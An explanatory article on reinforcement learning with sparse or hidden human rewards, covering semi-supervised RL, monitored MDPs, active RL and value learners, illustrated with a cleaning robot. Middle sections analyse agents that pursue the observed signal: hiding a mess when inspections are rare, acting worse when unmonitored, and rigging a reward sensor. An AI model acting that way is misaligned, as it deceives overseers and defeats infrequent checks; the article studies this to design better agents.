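# Learning a Hidden Reward Function When Reward Cannot Be Given at Every Step

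## Rewards, and why a person cannot give one for every step

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over time. In a video game, the score supplies the rewards automatically. When the task is to clean an office or treat a patient, a person has to judge what happened, and nobody can do that after every action. One approach is for the agent to treat the reward as a fixed function that it mostly cannot see, and to infer that function from the evidence people can provide, such as occasional scores, demonstrations, comparisons of two attempts, and corrections.

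### The Markov decision process

Researchers usually model a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. A robot cleaning an office at night is one example. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar robot to illustrate how AI systems can cause harm by accident.

The state, s, is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, including where the robot is, what is on the floor, how full the bin is, and how much charge remains. The action, a, is what the robot does, such as driving forward, picking something up, dropping it in the bin, or putting it on the lost-property shelf. A transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s′. For example, if the robot grabs a half-full paper cup, it may have a 90% chance of holding the cup and a 10% chance of spilling it. "Markov" means these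 probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

The reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each state-action pair, which is a state s together with an action a taken in it. The reward depends on both because the same action can be good in one state and terrible in another. For example, the robot might get +2 for dropping the object in its gripper into the bin if the object is a sweet wrapper, but −10 if it is somebody's phone.

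What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of all its rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the fourth step adds 7.29 to the return. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in every state. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) notes that at least one optimal policy exists if there are finitely many states and actions, rewards are bounded, and neither the rewards nor the transitions change over time.

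The agent starts out knowing neither P nor R. Q-learning, one of the commonest algorithms, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from each state-action pair, and after every step it nudges the estimate towards what just happened:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here α sets the size of the update, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The agent can get everything on the right-hand side except r from its observations and its own estimates. Something or someone must supply r for every update, and in practice there are millions of updates.

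Textbooks use the word "reward" for both the latent reward function and the reward signal, which differ once a person has to supply the signal. The latent reward function, R, determines how good each state-action pair is, whether or not anyone shows the agent its values. The reward signal is the number the agent receives, and it can be missing, wrong or tampered with.

### What it would cost to judge every step

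*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained each of its game-playing agents on an Atari video game for 50 million steps, and the contractors hired to judge the play took three to five seconds per judgement. At five seconds each, judging every step would take 250 million seconds, or about 69,000 hours. That is roughly 35 years of full-time work for one person, at 2,000 hours a year, to train one agent on one game. At three seconds each, it would take about 21 years. Paying the US minimum wage for the 69,000 hours would cost roughly half a million dollars, while Christiano and colleagues put the computing cost of a training run at about $25.

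The five-second figure comes from contractors who compared pairs of clips, each a second or two long, rather than scoring single steps. Scoring single steps would probably not be much faster, because raters who saw very short clips spent much of their time working out what was happening.

Judging only 1% of the steps would still take half a million judgements and about 700 hours, or some four months of full-time work. Christiano and colleagues used around five hours of judging per game. Each judgement covered two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 judgements covered 275,000 steps, about 0.5% of the total. A reward model, which is a trained predictor of the reward, supplied the reward for the rest.

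People also have to keep giving new judgements. In image recognition, one large set of labelled pictures can train any number of models. Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, an essay on the use of costly human judgement in training, points out that judgements of behaviour are harder to reuse, because they concern what one particular learner did in the situations it got itself into. A different robot gets into different situations, and so does the same robot after another month of practice.

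Speed is an obstacle as well as money. The Atari agents took about 15 steps per second of play, so the game advances 75 steps in the five seconds a person spends judging one. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) observe in *Active Reinforcement Learning* that a person cannot give instantaneous rewards to an agent that acts on a much shorter time-scale than they do, and that just keeping someone on call has a cost. Amodei and colleagues raise the same worry about having a person approve risky actions before the agent takes them, because there may be too many and they may come too fast.

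Some results also arrive late. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial, where the rewards are patient outcomes that require expensive medical tests to measure. The cleaning robot may throw out something on Friday night that its owner doesn't miss until Monday.

A good judgement can take hours. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the objective for the robot might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result in detail. At three hours an inspection, someone working full time could give about 13 judgements a week. Quicker checks exist, such as whether any dirt is visible or whether the user looks pleased on walking in, but they do not measure quite the same thing, since the floor can be spotless even if the robot has thrown a phone in the bin.

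### Sparse, delayed and unobserved rewards

So the agent will often go without a reward signal. Reward signals can be limited in several ways, and people mix them up. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which reviews methods for working out which actions deserve credit for an outcome, notes that the literature often confuses sparse rewards with delayed ones. Unobserved rewards are different from both.

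Take a very short night's work of five actions. The table gives what the robot receives in each case.

| | Picks up wrapper | Bins wrapper | Wipes desk | Bins a phone | Returns to dock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reward shown | +1 | +2 | +1 | −10 | 0 |
| Sparse | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Delayed | – | – | – | – | −6 in total |
| Partly unobserved | +1 | hidden | hidden | hidden | 0 |

A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, and the agent sees every zero. Sparsity is a property of the latent reward function. In the second row, for example, the designers care only about lost property. Learning is hard because the agent may try many actions before it receives a reward that distinguishes one from another. The survey defines sparsity by how much, on average, knowing the action changes the probabilities of the possible returns. A task is sparse if this change is small even under the most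 informative policy.

When reward is delayed, an action may matter a great deal, but its reward comes long afterwards. The extreme case is a single score for a whole episode, which is one complete run of the task (here, one night). *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) makes the usual assumption that this score is the sum of the rewards for the separate steps. The robot gets −6 and has to work out which of its five actions were to blame. Many algorithms assign more of the blame to recent actions, which in this case would mean blaming the trip back to the dock, though it did no harm.

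An unobserved reward is one that the agent earned but did not see. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models this case formally by adding a second process to the environment, the monitor, which governs whether the agent sees the reward. In the version in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025), the environment generates a reward at every step, and the monitor either passes on the true value or returns a blank, written ⊥. The paper's example is a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent stops seeing rewards, but the task has not changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. The agent's goal is still to maximize the full return, including hidden rewards.

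A blank therefore differs from a zero, which is a measurement showing that the robot's action was neutral. If a programmer stores each blank as a zero, the robot in the bottom row will learn that binning a phone is about as serious as parking. The mathematics alone would allow a monitor to return zero every time, so Kazemipour and colleagues assume that the monitor is "truthful", meaning that it reveals either the real reward or nothing.

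Hidden rewards are also a separate problem from sparse rewards. Parisi and colleagues argue in *Beyond Optimism* that a task can be full of visible, informative rewards and still be hard if a few important ones are hidden. The robot might see a useful reward for every wrapper and every desk, hundreds a night, and still not know the rewards involving phones.

Delayed and missing rewards partly overlap. *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (2025), which deals with learning from logged decisions, marks each logged reward as observed or unavailable and includes delay among the reasons a reward may be unavailable. If Friday's reward arrives on Monday, it counts as missing until then.

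### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

In an informal essay in 2016, Paul Christiano gave the name semi-supervised reinforcement learning to training an agent on a mixture of shown and hidden rewards. The name comes from semi-supervised learning, where a program learns to classify from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The same year, Amodei and colleagues, including Christiano, adopted the idea as a framework for what they called scalable oversight, which means getting safe behaviour from a system when people can check only a little of what it does.

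Under this definition, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes. These are labelled, where a label is any feedback that reveals something about the latent reward, and the rest are unlabelled. Performance still counts the reward from all episodes, whether or not the agent sees it. For example, a robot that cleans well on the one night in ten when someone inspects, but stays in its dock on the other nine, would score very badly.

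An agent can receive reward labels in two ways. In the random setting, it sees the reward on a random subset of steps or episodes. In the active setting, it requests labels where it would learn most from them, while trying to limit both its queries and its training time. Amodei and colleagues thought the active setting was more interesting, and they also allowed for settings in between. Krueger and colleagues, who first presented their work at a workshop in the same year, give the agent a fixed penalty for each reward it observes. Its objective is the total reward, including rewards it never observes, minus these penalties.

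The obvious baseline is to throw away the unlabelled episodes and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest. This works, but slowly. If learning to clean takes 1,000 labelled nights and one night in ten has a label, the robot needs 10,000 nights. According to *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward*, discarding cases without a reward does not bias the estimates but makes them noisy, because it also throws away everything else those cases recorded. The estimates stay unbiased because the paper's set-up assumes that whether a reward is observed can depend on the situation but not on what the agent did in it. If a supervisor inspects only after something has gone wrong, that assumption fails, and the labelled nights make the robot's performance look much worse than it is.

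Amodei and colleagues set the goal of learning almost as fast and as robustly as if every episode had a label. This is plausible because an unlabelled night lacks only R and still shows the robot how the world behaves, such as which cups spill, how long the corridor takes and when the battery dies. *Generalized Linear Markov Decision Process* (2025) isolates this effect on small simulated tasks, each eight steps long with four possible actions. The experimenters hid the rewards on a varying share of 1,000 or 1,500 recorded runs. Their method estimated rewards from the labelled runs and transitions from all of them. At every share tested, it found better policies on average than standard methods that used only the labelled runs. As the labelled share grew, its performance approached that of a version given every reward.

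In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed starting with toy control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with rewards given on a random 10% of episodes. They thought success there was quite likely. They suggested moving on to Atari games, where an agent might learn from a handful of well-chosen requests for reward. A year later, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games using human comparisons in place of the true reward, which stayed hidden throughout. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016) used the term "semi-supervised reinforcement learning" for a different problem, in which the reward is available in some environments but not in others, and the agent has to succeed in both kinds. Much of the later work on the original problem uses other names, such as monitored Markov decision processes.

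### Prior, likelihood and posterior

An agent with few labels has to consider several candidate reward functions, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to weigh them. Suppose the robot has two candidates, "tidy", under which only a clear floor matters, and "careful", under which people's belongings matter too. It starts with a prior probability of 50% for each. The user then watches two clips and prefers the one where the robot puts a phone on the shelf to the one where it throws the phone away. The likelihood is the probability of that preference under each candidate, say 0.2 under "tidy" and 0.9 under "careful". Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.10 and 0.45. Dividing each product by their sum gives the posterior, or updated probabilities, of 18% for "tidy" and 82% for "careful".

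The same rule applies when a reward is missing. If rewards go missing at random, a missing reward is equally probable under every candidate reward function, so the posterior doesn't change. But if the user only writes in to complain, a week without messages is more probable if the robot has been doing well, so it is evidence for the candidates that rate the robot's behavior highly.

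## What changes when the agent pursues a reward it cannot see

The robot needs an objective as well as a posterior over reward functions to decide what to do. It can try to collect as much reward signal as possible, or it can try to maximize the latent reward. Both objectives lead to the same behaviour if a person judges every step correctly, but they can lead to different behaviour when some rewards are missing.

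### Two objectives

The usual objective in reinforcement learning is to maximise the expected sum of the signals the agent receives:

E[ r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + γ²r̂₃ + … ]

Here r̂₁ is the number the agent receives after its first action, and so on. When a reward is missing, the programmer has to choose a value to use in its place in this sum, and zero is the obvious choice.

The alternative is to maximise expected latent reward, averaged over the posterior:

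Σ P(R | D) × E[ R(s₁, a₁) + γR(s₂, a₂) + γ²R(s₃, a₃) + … ]

The sum runs over the candidate reward functions R, and D is the evidence so far. The agent uses signals only as evidence about R; they are not part of the quantity it maximises. For the robot that gave 18% to "tidy" and 82% to "careful", if binning a phone is worth +2 under "tidy" and −10 under "careful", the weighted average is about −7.8. The robot counts that loss whether or not anybody is watching.

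### Value learners and fixed goals

This second objective goes back to Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. Dewey objected that an agent built to maximise expected rewards has a goal that does not match human goals, and proposed "value learners", which start without knowing their utility function and learn it as they go. (A utility function gives a score to a whole outcome. The return under a reward function is one example.) For each action a, a value learner computes

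Σ P(h | a) × [ Σ P(U | h) U(h) ]

The outer sum runs over possible futures h, each a complete record of what the agent sees and does, and the inner sum runs over utility functions U. The agent judges each future by the beliefs it would hold at the end of it, not by its current beliefs. The designer has to supply P(U | h), or in Dewey's words "an idea of what constitutes evidence" about the utility function.

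Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, instead gave the agent a fixed utility function, defined over its learned model of the world rather than over what it observes. For example, the function could equal 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent always knows that John Smith's health is the goal, even when it is unsure whether he is healthy. The drawback, according to Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, is that somebody has to write the function by hand. That is hard for a vague goal such as making people happy, and harder still if the function has to refer to things inside a neural network that its designers cannot read.

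A value learner avoids this, but not completely. *Value learners & wireheading*, a commentary on Dewey's paper, points out that if utility depends on the agent's history, then a rule for changing utility functions in response to that history is itself a utility function. In the formula above, the inner sum is a function of h, so a value learner has a fixed utility function that contains a rule for learning. If the designers get the rule wrong, for example by having the robot treat every smile as approval, more smiles will make the robot more confident in its mistake.

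In principle, a reward signal could work as well as a latent objective. Amodei and colleagues note that for any true objective there is an equivalent reward function defined on the agent's actions and observations, but its long-term dependencies are often too complicated for anyone to use it in practice. The case for the latent objective is therefore partly practical, because it may be easier to describe what counts as evidence of good work than to build a signal that is right in every situation.

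### What each objective does with silence

Suppose the agent sees each reward with a fixed probability p, whatever it does, and counts unseen rewards as zero. The expected signal for a state-action pair is then p × R(s, a). Every expected return shrinks by the same factor, so the best policy does not change.

Learning is slower, though. If an action is always worth 1 but shows its reward one time in ten, the signals average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The robot then needs about 900 tries before the typical error in its estimate falls to a tenth of that average. If it kept track of which signals were blanks, it would learn the value the first time it saw the reward, after ten tries on average. It also matters that blanks count as zero. If they counted as −1 and the robot could end its night early, it would learn to go straight back to its dock.

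The best policy can change when the action affects whether the reward is hidden. Suppose the robot keeps finding grey cables on the floor. It can put a cable on the lost-property shelf (action A), which somebody always sees, or drop it down a rubbish chute (action B), where nobody ever sees the result. A is worth −0.1 because the cable clutters the shelf. B is worth −1 if people need these cables and 0 if they are junk.

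A robot that treats missing feedback as zero reward compares −0.1 with 0 and picks B. It would keep picking B even if every cable belonged to somebody. A robot that pursues the latent reward compares −0.1 with −q, where q is the probability it assigns to people needing the cables. It picks A whenever q is above 0.1.

Dropping the unlabelled episodes doesn't solve the problem. The robot then has plenty of data on A and none on B, so B keeps the initial value the programmer gave it. If that value was 0, the robot picks B. On the remaining episodes, a robot that throws away half the cables averages −0.1, the same as a robot that shelves them all.

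| How the robot treats a blank | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores it as zero | −0.1 | 0 | B |
| Drops it | −0.1 | the starting value | A or B |
| Assumes the worst | −0.1 | −1 | A |
| Averages over the posterior | −0.1 | −q | A if q is above 0.1 |

Dropping unseen rewards works much better if somebody occasionally sees B. Suppose B is harmful, with a reward of −1, and the robot sees that reward 5% of the time. Counting the unseen rewards as zero gives B an average of −0.05, which still beats A, whereas dropping them gives B an average of −1, so the robot avoids it.

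When nobody ever sees B, the posterior stays equal to the prior, so the choice depends on the designer's initial guess about q. Kazemipour and colleagues avoid this guess by having the agent assume the worst about any reward it still has not seen after enough attempts. In their example, an agent can take some gold or choose an action whose outcome it can never see, which leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent assumes the action leads to the snake, so it takes the gold. This rule makes the agent too cautious. A robot that is 99% sure the cables are junk would still shelve every one, losing 0.1 each time to avoid an expected loss of 0.01. Many exploration methods have the opposite problem because they add a bonus to actions whose rewards the agent has rarely seen. For B the bonus would never shrink, so the robot would keep trying B forever.

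A delayed penalty may not make up for missing feedback. If a household robot spills water while its owner is out, the owner could come home, find the floor wet and complain. But Parisi and colleagues argue in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* that the water may dry first, or the robot may spill only where the owner won't notice.

The signal objective can also make an agent ask for monitoring too often. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a simulated robot to water eight plants. The robot received a reward of +1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for overwatering and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. At every step it could ask for monitoring, which revealed the reward for that step but carried a penalty of 0.2. The best policy is to water the plants properly and never ask, although the robot has to ask for a while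 to learn this.

The version that scored blanks as zero ended up asking all the time. Under that scoring, watering a dry plant earns 0.8 with monitoring and nothing without it. It would have collected more by asking only when it watered, so the constant asking probably also reflects imperfect learning. A version that discarded the blank steps asked only when watering. A third version trained a reward model on the rewards it saw and used the model's predictions at every step. It quickly learned to stop asking, and its returns came close to the best possible.

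### What an answer is worth

Suppose the cable robot can ask its owner, before it acts, whether anybody needs the cables. If it considers both answers equally likely and doesn't ask, it picks A and gets −0.1. If it asks, half the time it learns that people need the cables and picks A, for −0.1. The other half, it learns that they are junk and picks B, for 0. The average is −0.05, so the answer is worth 0.05, and the robot should ask if asking reduces its reward by less than that. The same answer applies to all grey cables, so with 100 of them to deal with, it would be worth about 5.

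The owner's answer is worth most when the two actions' expected rewards are closest, which need not be when the robot is most uncertain. At q = 0.1 the two actions are equally good, and the answer is worth 0.09. At q = 0.99 the robot will almost certainly shelve the cables with or without the answer, so the answer is worth only 0.001. The answer is worth nothing at any q to a robot that scores silence as zero, because it expects 0 from B whatever the owner says.

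The robot will see value in asking only if it scores each possible future using the beliefs it would have by then, as Dewey's formula does. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. If the drone averages its two possible goals into one before it plans, both destinations look equally good, so it sees no reason to find out where the customer is. The cable robot would make the same mistake if it averaged its two reward functions at the start and permanently scored B at −0.5. B would then look worse than A whatever the owner said.

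### Three claimed advantages for alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. The latent objective might help in three ways: labels can generalise to unlabelled cases, the agent has a reason to seek information about what people want, and the agent gains nothing from the signal itself. All three assume that the agent maximises the posterior average, but training a network on estimated rewards doesn't guarantee that it will.

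An agent can generalise from labels only if it makes assumptions that connect one case with another. If it treats the reward of every state-action pair as a separate unknown, it will learn nothing about black cables from a thousand labels on grey ones. A neural network makes such connections automatically, though they may be wrong. In another of their experiments, Mohammedalamen and Bowling monitored only the left half of the room. The robot watered the plants properly in both halves, and its reward model was about equally accurate in both. A robot that treated missing rewards as zero would have had no reason to water anything on the right.

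The experimenters then added cacti to the unmonitored half, where watering one reduced the reward by 1. The robot watered them about as often as it watered the plants. Its reward model was almost perfect in the monitored half, so nothing the robot saw there would have revealed the problem.

A more cautious design helped in a further experiment, which placed unfamiliar plants in the unmonitored half. The experimenters trained 500 reward models and optimised the policy against the worst of ten drawn at random. The network received each type of plant as a three-digit code, and one unfamiliar plant had the code 100, which differs in every digit from the cactus code, 011. With a single reward model, the robot watered that plant about as often as the ordinary ones, though results varied widely between runs. The robot with the cautious design watered it about a fifth as often, and gave the ordinary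 plants slightly more water than before. The caution came from disagreement between the models, so it would not have helped if they had all made the same mistake.

The agent seeks information only if it is unsure about something that could change its decision and the answer depends on the latent reward. If the robot's prior assigns zero probability to people needing the cables, no answer can change its decision, so it will never ask.

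Hibbard gives a small example of an agent that keeps gathering information because its goal depends on something it can't see. The world consists of three on/off variables. The agent sees two of them and scores 1 whenever its action matches the third, which it can infer from the others. It can also overwrite its own observations with any values it likes, but this earns it nothing because the score depends on the real variable, which it would soon lose track of. The world follows a regular sequence but has a 1% chance of departing from it at each step, so after 69 steps without looking there is an even chance that it has departed at least once. The agent therefore leaves its observations alone. Hibbard adds that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need observations. Similarly, a robot that is certain of the reward function stops asking about it.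 Some proposals for agents that let people switch them off rely on the agent's uncertainty about the reward function.

The claim that the agent gains nothing from the signal as such needs the most care. Everitt and Hutter show that it fails for the simplest kind of value learner. Suppose the agent takes every signal at face value, so that receiving r in state s convinces it that s is worth r. Its expected latent reward after the signal is then exactly the signal:

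Σ P(u | s, r) u(s) = r

Averaging over the signals the agent might receive gives the expected signal, so pursuing the latent reward becomes the same as pursuing the signal. The agent then has just as much reason to rig its reward sensor as one that pursues the signal directly. Pursuing the latent reward has an advantage only if the agent's beliefs allow for signals that don't reflect that reward, or if something stops the agent from corrupting the signals. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies the related danger that an agent learning its values will try to steer what it learns.

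### Whether a rare but reliable verdict rewards openness

Amodei and colleagues suggest a further benefit when the real reward comes from a rare and careful inspection. The robot would have reason to learn how well quicker checks, such as asking the user or looking for visible dirt, predict the inspection's result. Hiding a mess under the rug would make these checks less reliable, because the user would look pleased with a floor that an inspector would mark down. The robot would therefore avoid hiding messes, and more generally it may have an incentive to communicate and be transparent.

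The conclusion is plausible, but probably not mainly because of the clues. A robot that sweeps a mess under the rug knows the mess is there, so it can discount the user's smile. The low latent reward of a hidden mess deters the robot, which counts that reward even on nights without an inspection. The user's reaction is useful only if the robot doesn't know whether the user would mind. In that case, showing the user the mess is like any other query, and is worth doing if the answer could change what the robot does.

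A robot that pursues the signal may well hide the mess, no matter how reliable the inspector is. Suppose cleaning it up uses battery charge, giving a reward of −0.1 that the robot registers every night, while hiding it gives a reward of −1 that the robot registers only when somebody inspects. If somebody inspects one night in twenty, the expected signal is −0.05 for hiding the mess and −0.1 for cleaning it up, so the robot hides it. A robot that pursues the latent reward cleans up the mess, because it compares −0.1 for cleaning with the full −1 for hiding.

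The verdict also has to be reliable about the things a robot could hide. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that people mind hidden messes. A mess ends up under the rug by accident, and the room passes inspection. If the robot knows that inspectors lift the rug only one time in five, it calculates that the room would pass with probability 0.8 if people mind and 1 if they don't. The pass therefore lowers its estimate that people mind from 50% to 44%, and it keeps cleaning. If it wrongly believes that inspectors always lift the rug, that one pass convinces it that nobody minds.

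This kind of openness also lasts only while the agent has something to learn. In the watering experiment, the robot with the reward model stopped asking for monitoring once it could judge its own work, and the robot that asked for monitoring all the time was pursuing the signal. The experiment can't show whether an agent would seek monitoring in order to learn, because the robots explored by trying random actions. Amodei and colleagues proposed a more direct test of the claim about hiding. An agent learns to play Atari games mostly from the score on the screen, with a few reports of the real score, and it can change the displayed score without changing the real one.

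## Learning when the reward is shown only some of the time

The watering robots discovered monitoring by trying random actions, which would take a lot of an owner's time. More careful methods determine when seeing the reward is worthwhile and what to assume about rewards that are never shown.

### Paying for each look

In active reinforcement learning, the agent decides at every step whether to pay a fixed cost c to see its reward. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial in which two treatments are cheap, but having doctors evaluate the result costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients, the average difference between the treatments is tiny. At some point another evaluation is not worth £5,000, but ordinary reinforcement learning has no term for that cost.

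The simplest version is a multi-armed bandit, a task with a single state in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms after the levers on slot machines. Krueger and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is what the agent loses over n rounds compared with someone who always picks the best arm and never looks:

Regret = E[ Σ (μ* − R_t + c Q_t) ]

Here μ* is the best arm's average reward, R_t is the reward earned in round t, and Q_t is 1 if the agent looked at that reward and 0 if it didn't.

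In an ordinary bandit, the best achievable worst-case regret over n rounds grows as n^(1/2). When the learner must pay to see rewards, it grows as n^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the regret over a million rounds is then 10,000 instead of 1,000.

The difference comes from arms that are nearly equal. Telling apart two arms whose mean rewards differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² observations, because the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. If observations are free, each try of the worse arm adds only Δ to the regret, for a total of about 1/Δ. If each observation adds a fixed amount c, the total is about c/Δ². An agent that never learns which arm is better may lose Δ in every round, or nΔ over n rounds. In the worst case, the regret from telling the arms apart equals this loss. For the ordinary bandit this happens at Δ = n^(−1/2), which gives a regret of n^(1/2).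 When each observation adds c, it happens at Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), which gives c^(1/3) n^(2/3).

The agent should do all its looking at the start of a bandit task and then stop for good. If a look isn't worth c now, it won't be worth c later, because the agent will know no more than it does now and will have fewer rounds left in which to use the answer.

### Why the usual exploration methods never ask

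Many exploration methods are optimistic, meaning they act as if each uncertain reward were as high as is plausible. Another common method, Thompson sampling, draws one candidate reward function from the posterior and acts as if it were true. Both work well when trying an action automatically reveals its reward.

Neither method can determine when an agent should give up c to observe the reward. Both plan as though the agent already knew the reward function, in which case it would have no reason to observe the reward. Q-learning fails for a different reason. Observing the reward doesn't change it, so the algorithm learns that every action is worth c less with an observation than without one, and the agent stops observing.

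Calculating the value of a single look doesn't fix this. Suppose arm A has paid out on 12 of 20 looks and arm B on 10 of 20. One more success would raise B's average only to 0.52, still below A's 0.60. No single look can change the agent's choice, so each one appears worthless, even though 30 more looks might well show that B is better.

Krueger and colleagues' "mind-changing cost heuristic" therefore estimates how many looks in a row it would take to bring the second-best arm level with the best. The agent looks only if their total cost is below a set multiple of the regret it expects from committing now. In their simulations, the heuristic never quite beat the best alternative at any single cost, but it was more robust to changes in the cost.

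### Where to look

With more than one state, the agent also has to decide which rewards to observe. Observing a reward is useless if no policy can avoid it. For example, every game of chess passes through the starting position exactly once, so knowing the reward there wouldn't change any move. Krueger and colleagues built a test environment around this idea called the "long-Y". It is a long corridor that forks at the end, so only the rewards in the two states after the fork are worth observing. Schulze and Evans add the opposite case, in which the fork comes first. Every reward on both branches then affects the choice between them, so all of them may be worth observing.

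The agent can learn the layout of the environment without asking to see any rewards, so sometimes it should first explore to find where the paths fork, and only then start asking to see rewards.

Krueger and colleagues turn this into a rule for how many times to look at the reward of each state-action pair:

N(s, a) = k × E × VOI / c

VOI, the value of information, is the extra return per episode that the agent expects from knowing R(s, a). E is the number of episodes left, and k sets how readily the agent looks. If knowing about the grey cables adds 0.05 to the return each night, 200 nights remain, a look costs 2 and k is 1, the robot should look five times. For a pair the agent cannot avoid, VOI and N are both zero.

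The rule doesn't account for noise in the reward. Learning an action's reward may take hundreds of observations if the reward varies a lot, but only one if it is always the same. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that they use the value of knowing the reward perfectly, not the value of one noisy observation.

The experiments tested the rule over 4,096 episodes on the long-Y, on a ten-state chain with a reward only at the end, and on a small grid, with each look at a reward deducting 1 or 10 from the total. The rule did best in the long-Y, where it did not look at rewards in the corridor. In the chain, it earned higher returns than a method that looked at every state-action pair the same number of times, with that number chosen by simulation, but it finished behind that method once the looks were deducted. When the deduction was large, never looking did remarkably well in the chain. These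 experiments were preliminary and used tiny problems, so they provide little evidence about which method is best in general.

### Planning over beliefs

In principle, an agent can solve the problem exactly by treating its beliefs about the reward as part of its state. These beliefs change only when the agent sees a reward, so planning with them values information correctly. The difficulty is that the number of states grows quickly. For a bandit whose arms pay either 0 or 1, Krueger and colleagues give the number of states as around n^(2K), where n is the number of rounds and K is the number of arms. With 40 rounds, that is about 2.6 million states for two arms and more than 10^19 for six.

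Schulze and Evans instead estimate the value of each choice by simulating many possible futures. BAMCP, an existing algorithm of this kind, observes the reward only if doing so improves the outcome in its simulations. But the simulated agent learns only from real observations, so simulated observations don't improve its later choices, and BAMCP has no reason to make real ones. Their version, BAMCP++, lets the simulated agent learn during the simulation.

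One test used two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and each observation of the reward subtracted 0.5 from the return. An agent averages 0.5 per round if it chooses blindly and 0.8 if it knows the better arm. Over 30 rounds, that knowledge adds 9 to the expected return, enough to offset 18 observations. BAMCP still almost never observed the reward. BAMCP++ came close to the best possible return whenever there were more than 15 rounds.

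On 25 random tasks with five states and three actions, BAMCP++ averaged a return of 60.2, against 55.7 for a simple rule that observes the reward for each state-action pair the first N times the pair comes up. On a ten-state task with an early fork and 50 episodes, the simple rule did better, with a return of 42.9 against 32.9. The planning horizon on that task was 250 steps, but BAMCP++ had no more simulations to cover it than on the short tasks. The rewards were also all about equally noisy, so one value of N suited them all, an advantage the simple rule might not have on other tasks.

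### When the agent can't simply buy a look

Active reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can always see the reward by accepting a fixed penalty. Monitored Markov decision processes drop this assumption and add a monitor, which determines whether the agent sees the reward. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards. Its state might include whether the supervisor is in the room or whether the camera has any charge left, and the agent's actions in the environment can change it. At each step the agent picks one action for the environment and one for the monitor. The monitor's rewards, which are typically negative because monitoring uses resources, also count towards the return. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which the monitor has a single "ask" action that always reveals the reward.

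Algorithms for these problems rely on the monitor being truthful. A supervisor who sometimes gives false scores breaks this assumption.

Parisi and colleagues, in *Beyond Optimism*, use a corridor to show how optimism fails when rewards are sometimes hidden. A small coin lies at the left end and a large coin at the right, and the agent starts next to the small one. Pushing a button turns on monitoring, which lets the agent see what the coins are worth but carries a penalty of 1 per step. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button, because the coin's reward counts even if the agent never sees it.

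An optimistic agent starts by rating both coins equally highly. If it could see the rewards, it would take the small coin, lower its estimate of that coin and try the large one. But without monitoring it receives only a blank, ⊥, so its estimate of the small coin never falls. It expects that pushing the button would only reduce its total reward, and that the large coin, which is further away, is no better than the small one. The agent therefore takes the small coin every time. A reward model that fills in the blanks doesn't help, because the agent never sees a coin's reward for the model to learn from.

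### Directed Exploration-Exploitation

Parisi and colleagues' solution is to stop using reward estimates to decide where to explore. At each step t, their algorithm, Directed Exploration-Exploitation, does the following:

1. It finds the state-action pair that the agent has tried least often, counting the states and actions of the environment and monitor together. This pair becomes the goal. A fixed order settles ties, so that the agent doesn't switch goals halfway.
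2. It divides log t by the number of times the agent has tried the goal.
3. If the result is above a threshold, the agent heads for the goal. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated return.

Exploration becomes rarer but never stops. With a threshold of 1, the agent explores at step 10,000 only if it has tried some pair nine times or fewer, and at step 1,000,000 only if it has tried some pair 13 times or fewer.

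The agent learns a "successor function" for every state-action pair so that it can reach its goals quickly. It learns each function by running Q-learning with an invented reward of 1 for reaching the pair and 0 otherwise. The agent can always tell whether it has reached the pair, so it always observes this reward, whatever the monitor does. In the corridor, pushing the button is an action the agent has rarely tried, so it eventually tries it. Taking a coin with monitoring on is a separate pair from taking it with monitoring off, so the agent eventually sees what both coins are worth.

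Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent ends up with an optimal policy. The expected share of the first t steps that it spends exploring is less than

|S| |A| D (log t / β + 1) / t

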